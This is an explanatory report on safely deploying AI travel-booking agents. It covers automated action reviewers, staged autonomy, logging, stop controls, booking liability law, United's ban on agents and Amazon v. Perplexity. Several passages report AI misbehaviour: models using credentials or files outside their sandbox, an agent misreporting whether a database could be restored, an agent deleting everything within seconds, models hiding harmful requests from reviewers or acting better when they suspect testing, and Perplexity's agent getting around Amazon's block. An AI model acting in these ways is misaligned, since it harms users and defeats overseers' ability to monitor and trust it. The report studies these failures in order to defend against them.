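Anthropic compared its auto mode reviewer with human reviewers. A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run an obviously dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, but auto mode's rate stayed level.

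The testers were working on somebody else's project and had little to lose, so 13.6% is probably too low for a person spending their own $780. The prompts also showed technical commands, which are harder to read than a price and a date. The decline over the session is more relevant to travel, because it suggests that an agent should ask for approval rarely. Anthropic accepts that replacing careful manual approval with auto mode is arguably a step backwards, and recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

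Data from real use show the same pattern but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two sets of sessions may have involved different work.

Reviewers can also seem more effective than they are. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 720 prompt injection attempts against each of several models. None succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the reviewer had almost nothing to stop. OpenAI's reviewer made a larger difference, cutting the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI had released a newer version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

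Trębacz and colleagues list limits of their reviewer that apply to any design of this kind. Testers misled it into approving actions, and it never sees what happens inside the sandbox. It also isn't meant to catch a model that deliberately hides its purpose, since such a model can make a harmful request look ordinary.

If a booking agent calls an airline's interface, a reviewer that sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions can notice that the agent chose 9 February when the user asked for 9 March, because the call includes the date. If the agent books on a website, the reviewer may see only a click. The harness should therefore also give the reviewer the checkout details that a confirmation shows, as fixed fields. Anthropic hides pages from its reviewer to protect it from planted instructions, and adding these fields loses little of that protection because a date field has no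 room for an instruction.

The developer can also make the reviewer more cautious about some types of action than others. If the 8.5% false-positive rate of Anthropic's first stage held for travel, that stage alone would wrongly question a payment on about 16% of trips with two payments. That is tolerable because missing a bad payment is expensive. If the stage checked all 30 steps of each trip at the same rate, it would interrupt 93% of trips.

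### Whether newer models stay within their limits

A reviewer has less to catch if the agent seldom oversteps, but the evidence from late 2026 on whether agents do is mixed. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests showed more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. This shows that a newer model can be worse at staying within its task, and that a company's own tests can detect the problem before release.

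Anthropic's results are more encouraging. It tested how often Claude Mythos 5.2, running in a deliberately weakened sandbox, used credentials or files from outside it, much as Crane's agent used a token it had come across. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that the model did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. The drop from 39% is large, but the model still went outside its limits in about one scenario in thirty.

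Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its test results will look better than its behaviour in real use. Developers therefore need evidence from real bookings before they give an agent more freedom, and need to keep collecting it afterwards.

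### Extending freedom by stages

Companies already release agents in stages. Sam Altman told Ortiz that limiting dots to Pro subscribers at first would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use dots, and would also save computing power. Stages like this determine how many people have the agent. A developer also needs stages for what each agent may do, and the Lisbon agent could go through these five.

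| Stage | What the agent may do without asking | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Everything, with a simulated airline and hotel | None |
| Prepared bookings | Search and fill baskets, with approval for every booking | 300 simulated bookings with no wrong payment |
| Reversible steps | Place free holds and reserve refundable rooms | 300 prepared bookings with no serious error |
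| Small purchases | Buy within a purchase mandate, up to a set amount | Enough clean bookings to justify the amount |
| Overnight running | The same steps while the user is asleep | A successful test of the alerts and the stop control |

During the second stage, an error that the user catches still counts against the agent, because nobody would catch it overnight. A payment that the reviewer blocks also counts against it. Users also miss errors, so a person should compare a random sample of approved bookings with the original requests.

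The purchase limit for the fourth stage can be based on the agent's booking record. If an interruption costs $1 and the user notices 90% of errors, as before, the approval formula and the 3/n rule give a limit of about n ÷ 2.7 dollars for any purchase the agent should make alone after n bookings without an error.

| Clean bookings | Largest purchase without asking |
|---|---|
| 300 | $111 |
| 1,000 | $370 |
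| 2,100 | $778 |

After 300 error-free bookings, the agent could pay a restaurant deposit without asking for approval, but not buy a flight. Adding an automated reviewer would justify a higher spending limit only if the developer had measured what share of wrong bookings the reviewer catches. The user must also have agreed in advance to purchases of that kind.

The log should record each action, the time, the values on the page, the reviewer's decision and the approval or rule that allowed the action. The harness should write the log where the agent can't change it. The model's summary can't serve as the record, because an agent can report things incorrectly, as Lemkin's did when it gave him false information about whether he could restore the database.

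Alerts should reach the user at night only if waiting would be expensive. A payment with an unknown outcome, a second booking for the same dates and a free-cancellation deadline within the next few hours all justify an alert. A slightly cheaper room can wait for the morning report. The harness should also pause the agent if the log or the reviewer stops working, because otherwise the agent would continue with less supervision than the user agreed to. Repeated rejections are another warning sign. Claude Code stops and turns to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the run if no user is available.

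The stop control has to work regardless of what the model does. Pressing it on a phone should stop the agent's program, cancel its card tokens and end its login sessions, so that a copy of the agent still running elsewhere can't pay. A message saying "stop" is only more text for the model to process, as Yue found. Ordinary code should then list the open reservations, their deadlines and any payment still in progress, since stopping an agent halfway can leave the traveller with two hotel bookings. The developer should test the control during a simulated booking and measure how long the agent can still act after someone presses it, because in Crane's case nine seconds were enough to delete everything.

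The developer should decide in advance which incidents will send the agent back a stage. After a wrong payment, a disclosure of private data or any use of credentials outside the task, the agent should go back at once and stay there until somebody has found the cause. One error doesn't prove that the agent has become worse, because an agent with an error rate of 0.1% has about a 39% chance of making at least one error in 500 bookings. But returning to confirmations for a week costs each user only a few dollars' worth of time, which is little compared with a repeated $780 mistake.

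The agent should also go back to simulation when its model or harness changes, even if nothing has gone wrong. The reviewer needs regular tests with planted errors, such as a February flight or a hotel in the wrong city. If it starts to miss them, the agent should lose the freedom that depended on the reviewer, even if its own bookings have gone well.

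## Who answers for a wrong booking, and whether sellers allow agents

Suppose the Lisbon agent booked four hotel nights instead of three, and the traveller noticed only after the free-cancellation deadline. The $160 loss could fall on the traveller, the agent's maker, the hotel or the card issuer. It can't fall on the software, which has no money and can't be sued. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* rejects the idea that a company can push liability onto an AI agent. In most cases the traveller pays first and then has to persuade one of the others to pay it back.

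### Why the booking usually binds the traveller

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for someone else, such as a human travel agent. Software doesn't qualify, so American law mostly treats it as a tool of whoever uses it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that every state except New York has adopted, covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step. It lets two programs form a binding contract even if no human knew the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act also protects such contracts if the program's action is legally attributable to the person being bound.

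A court would probably attribute the booking to the traveller, although they could argue that this condition isn't met because they wanted a room for three nights. They gave the agent the task and the card, and the hotel saw only an ordinary order for four nights.

The model law lets an individual cancel the effect of a mistake they made while dealing with another party's electronic agent, if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must also report the error promptly and not have benefited from the purchase. This rule fits the Lisbon case badly because the traveller's own agent made the mistake, and most hotel sites show a summary before payment, which counts as a chance to correct it. General contract law also sometimes excuses a one-sided mistake, mainly when the other party knew or should have known about it, as a hotel might with an order for 400 nights. An order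 for four nights would not raise that suspicion.

### Disputing the charge with the card issuer

An American credit-card holder can dispute a billing error in writing within 60 days of the first statement that shows it. Billing errors include a wrong amount, a service the seller didn't deliver as agreed, and unauthorised use. If an agent mistakenly books a hotel room for 9 March and the hotel keeps the room free that night, the hotel has delivered what the agent ordered.

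The traveller's best remaining argument is that the charge was unauthorised. Federal law limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, which would save the traveller $110 here. But use is unauthorised only if whoever used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and the traveller let the agent use the card at this hotel. Debit cards offer even less protection, because their rules generally don't count a payment as unauthorised if the customer gave the card to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop that person's payments. Regulators wrote both sets of rules with human card users in mind, so the outcome of a dispute over software may be hard to predict.

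The traveller has a much better case if the hotel charges for four nights on a three-night reservation, or if a scam web page sends the agent to a fake hotel that provides no room.

### What the agent's maker owes

The terms set by an agent's maker usually limit what a user can recover from it for a date error. In its 2024 terms for users in the United States, for example, OpenAI told them to check the model's output and capped its own liability at the greater of $100 or the previous 12 months' fees. For someone who had paid $20 a month for the full year, the cap would have been $240. That is more than the lost $160, but to recover anything, the user would first have to show that OpenAI had broken a legal duty.

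Such terms don't fully settle who answers for a wrong booking. Morgan Lewis' *AI Concierge Services* (2026), a law firm's post that uses the Naples mix-up as an example, says that even if a company calls its software a mere tool, the service's design, promises and confirmation process may also matter. A disclaimer that tells travellers to check every detail is less convincing when the company advertises hands-free booking. Consumer protection law still applies, and the post quotes the Federal Trade Commission's 2024 statement that there is "no AI exemption from the laws on the books".

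The table applies these rules to several versions of the error, assuming that free cancellation has ended. The outcomes it lists are only likely, because courts have decided few such cases.

| What happened | Who probably bears the $160 |
|---|---|
| The user approved a screen that clearly showed four nights | The traveller |
| The user approved three nights and the agent then booked four | The traveller at first, with a good argument against the maker |
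| The agent booked four nights under a vague instruction and showed no confirmation | The traveller at first, with a weaker argument against the maker |
| The hotel's system changed the dates | The hotel |
| A booking site's own assistant gave the wrong dates | The booking site, unless its terms validly say otherwise |

A purchase mandate would help the maker if the user had approved four nights, and the traveller if the user had approved three.

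There is a reasonable case for makers to cover such losses voluntarily. A maker can protect every customer by adding one date check, while each traveller can only inspect their own booking. At a hypothetical rate of one $160 error per 100 bookings, refunds would average $1.60 per booking. However, users might read confirmations less carefully if someone else pays for mistakes. Morgan Lewis suggests that providers may exclude travellers who approved an accurate confirmation without reading it. This would limit the problem but also exclude many of the people who need a refund.

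Even a full refund may not cover the user's loss if the agent books the wrong city, because a replacement room at midnight may cost three times as much. The agent's maker should therefore state in its terms whether it covers the replacement, how quickly the user must report an error, and how to reach a person who can fix it.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known ruling on a travel company's AI came from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal in February 2024. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt had looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website. The airline's chatbot replied that customers could apply for its reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the actual policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada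 refused to refund the difference.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more accurate than another. Rivers found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

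The ruling is a poor guide to who is responsible for the extra hotel night. In that case the seller's chatbot misdescribed the seller's policy, whereas the Lisbon hotel described its room correctly and the buyer's agent chose the wrong dates. Moffatt also made the purchase personally, so the tribunal didn't have to decide whether software could commit a customer to a contract. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts.

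It is more relevant to Booking.com's Lola, because Booking.com sells the trip. If Lola told a user that a non-refundable room was refundable, Booking.com would have trouble blaming Lola. The same reasoning might apply to the maker of a general agent that describes a booking wrongly, but the maker could point out that it sold the user software, not the room.

### EU law in late 2026

The hotel's contract may be under Portuguese law, in which case the traveller may be able to rely on EU consumer rules. The 14-day right to cancel an online purchase doesn't cover hotel rooms booked for specific dates. Online sellers must give consumers a way to find and correct input errors before ordering, but a clear summary page is normally enough.

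The Package Travel Directive is more useful because it makes a trader who has agreed to arrange a package liable for booking errors, unless the traveller or unavoidable and extraordinary circumstances caused them. A travel company whose agent sells the flight and hotel together as a package could therefore owe the traveller the $160. It is much less clear whether the maker of a general agent counts as such a trader, especially if the agent buys from the airline and the hotel separately.

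New EU product liability rules apply to products that go on the market from 9 December 2026. They treat software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person doesn't have to prove negligence. They cover death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not the cost of a wasted hotel night. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. The EU's AI Act doesn't give travellers compensation for a wrong booking either.

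That leaves much of the question to national contract law. In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg examine whether an agent's autonomous actions are legally valid under EU contract law. They also argue that oversight should shift towards the software that coordinates several agents, where new kinds of misalignment can arise. In the Lisbon trip, an error by the flight agent could lead the hotel agent to make a wrong booking, and the traveller might have trouble proving which company caused it.

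### United's ban

The rules above assume that the seller accepts the agent's booking. United Airlines announced on 11 November 2026 that it would ban AI agents from making reservations for travellers, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026). The airline put the ban in its contract of carriage, the terms that passengers accept when they buy a ticket.

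*United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"* (Schlappig, 2026) quotes United's new clause, which prohibits using AI agents to make, change or service a ticket, or to buy any other product or service. The definition includes assistants and AI-enabled browsers that act even semi-autonomously, "whether or not Passenger or another individual supervises or approves its actions", so a user's confirmation doesn't make the booking acceptable to United. The definition also mentions searching, and Schlappig warns that the wording could affect tools that look for seats bookable with air miles.

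United can cancel reservations that break the rule, according to *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross, 2026). If United cancelled the traveller's $780 ticket shortly before departure, the traveller might lose the hotel as well.

United Airlines is restricting third-party AI agents on its website and app and through travel agencies and price-comparison services, citing security and safety (*United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents*, 2026). The company says that sharing login details with an outside assistant can expose personal data, and that the assistant may make unintended purchases or spend air miles. It says automated actions could also break federal rules, because a person has to acknowledge at check-in that their bags contain no banned substances, such as explosives.

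The security concern is valid for an agent that holds the user's password, but much weaker for one that pays with a token and never logs in to the user's account. The example about explosives concerns check-in, where the agent could let the traveller take over. Neither reason explains why United would object to an agent that fills in a booking form and lets the user approve it.

A commercial motive may better explain United's ban. Cross reports that the airline's chief executive, Scott Kirby, doesn't want agents to come between United and its customers, and that automated flight searches cost United money. But Cross doesn't quote Kirby, and Slashdot's *United Airlines Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf of Travelers* (2026) quotes Henry Harteveldt, an outside aviation analyst, making nearly the same two points. The explanation is plausible whoever gave it, since an agent that compares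 every airline gives United less chance to sell upgrades or keep a customer loyal.

Smalley (2026), in *United to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats*, quotes Raj Ananthanpillai, who runs an identity verification company and thinks that blocking agents "just delays the inevitable". Ananthanpillai wants wider use of verified identity tokens, which would suit the company's business but would also address United's worry about shared passwords. Smalley reports that Bank of America, which shares that worry, had warned customers a week earlier never to give agents their user IDs and passwords.

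United's statement targets "unauthorized" agents, so United may allow ones it approves. The clause Schlappig quotes has no exception for approved agents, so a developer should get any permission in writing.

A passenger might also object that only the agent saw the new term. United Airlines' *Contract of Carriage Document* (2025), an earlier version of the contract, already bound anyone who bought a ticket or accepted transport. But under a rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, an airline can't enforce a term that its ticket refers to but doesn't print unless the passenger had proper notice. It is unclear whether notice to the agent counts as notice to the passenger. The rule covers flights within the United States and its territories, so it may not help someone flying to Lisbon.

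### Sellers that welcome agents

Other sellers allow more, in different ways. Cross contrasts United with Southwest, which built a plugin that lets ChatGPT users browse its flights and then go to its website. The plugin brings Southwest customers but doesn't necessarily let an agent pay. Delta's own assistant can complete bookings for customers who log in, but Delta has no partnership that lets outside agents such as ChatGPT or Muse book directly.

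Expedia goes further by accepting bookings from Vayo, which belongs to a competitor's parent company. In the Travelport demonstration, announced the day after United's ban, a major airline's systems issued a ticket that an outside agent had booked. These sellers agreed to a particular connection with a known partner, which doesn't give every browser agent permission to operate their websites.

### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

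An agent's maker may argue that the agent needs only the user's permission to shop on a website, because anyone allowed to shop there can choose a tool to do it. Perplexity, an AI search company, argued this when Amazon sued it in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose built-in agent could shop from a user's Amazon account.

*Delegating to Machines*, a legal presentation, summarises the case. Amazon accused Perplexity of entering logged-in areas of its site without authorisation and disguising its agent as an ordinary Google Chrome browser. Amazon had told Perplexity's executives at least five times to stop. When Amazon added a technical barrier, Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to get around it. Amazon relied on the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law, which both prohibit unauthorised access to computers.

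On 9 March 2026, the district court found that Amazon was likely to win and ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's protected systems. The court held that a user's consent isn't enough, because a website's owner can prohibit an agent that the user has allowed. Perplexity appealed the next day, and the appeals court temporarily suspended the order later that month. A developer should check the status of the appeal before relying on the decision.

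The finding follows an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the same appeals court held that users' permission no longer protected a company after Facebook told it to stay away. But the order against Perplexity was preliminary, and the facts were unusually bad for the company. An agent that identifies itself and has received no warning is in a better position. Reading pages that anyone can open without an account is also safer, since the appeals court held in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) that this probably doesn't break the federal law. It may still breach a site's terms.

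On the Lisbon trip, the traveller may lose the ticket if the agent books with United. The agent's maker may also be sued if the agent keeps logging in to accounts at a site that has told the maker to stop.

### What to check before the agent books

The harness should store a permission for each seller: search only, search and book, or neither. A person should read the seller's terms before setting the permission and record the date, because United's terms changed overnight. If the terms allow searching but not booking, the agent can prepare the trip and leave the purchase to the user. If the ban covers even searching, as United's does, it is safer for the agent to stay off the seller's site until the seller gives permission. Booking the same flight through a travel agency doesn't avoid the ban.

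The agent should identify itself as software wherever the seller requires this, and it should never present itself as an ordinary browser. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signed its web requests so that sites could recognise them. If a site blocks the agent, the harness should stop and tell the user rather than hide the agent's identity to get past the block. The agent should also identify itself in phone calls and messages, because the EU's AI Act has required since August 2026 that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. An agent that phones the Lisbon hotel about a late arrival should therefore say at the start of the call that it is an AI system.

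An agent should leave some declarations to the traveller, including any statement about dangerous goods, whether at purchase or check-in, and any question about health or criminal convictions on a travel form. A general instruction to "handle my travel" doesn't include the facts needed to answer, such as what is in the suitcase.

The developer should keep the evidence it would need in a dispute. Morgan Lewis recommends deciding whether to retain chat records, confirmations and transaction logs. For the extra night, the developer should keep the original request, the hotel's cancellation terms and confirmation, and the harness's log. These records should leave out the passport number and the full card number, which wouldn't help settle the dispute. Deleting the records when the traveller gets home would be too early, because if the hotel charges the card on 13 March and the charge first appears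 on an April statement, the 60 days for disputing it may run into June.
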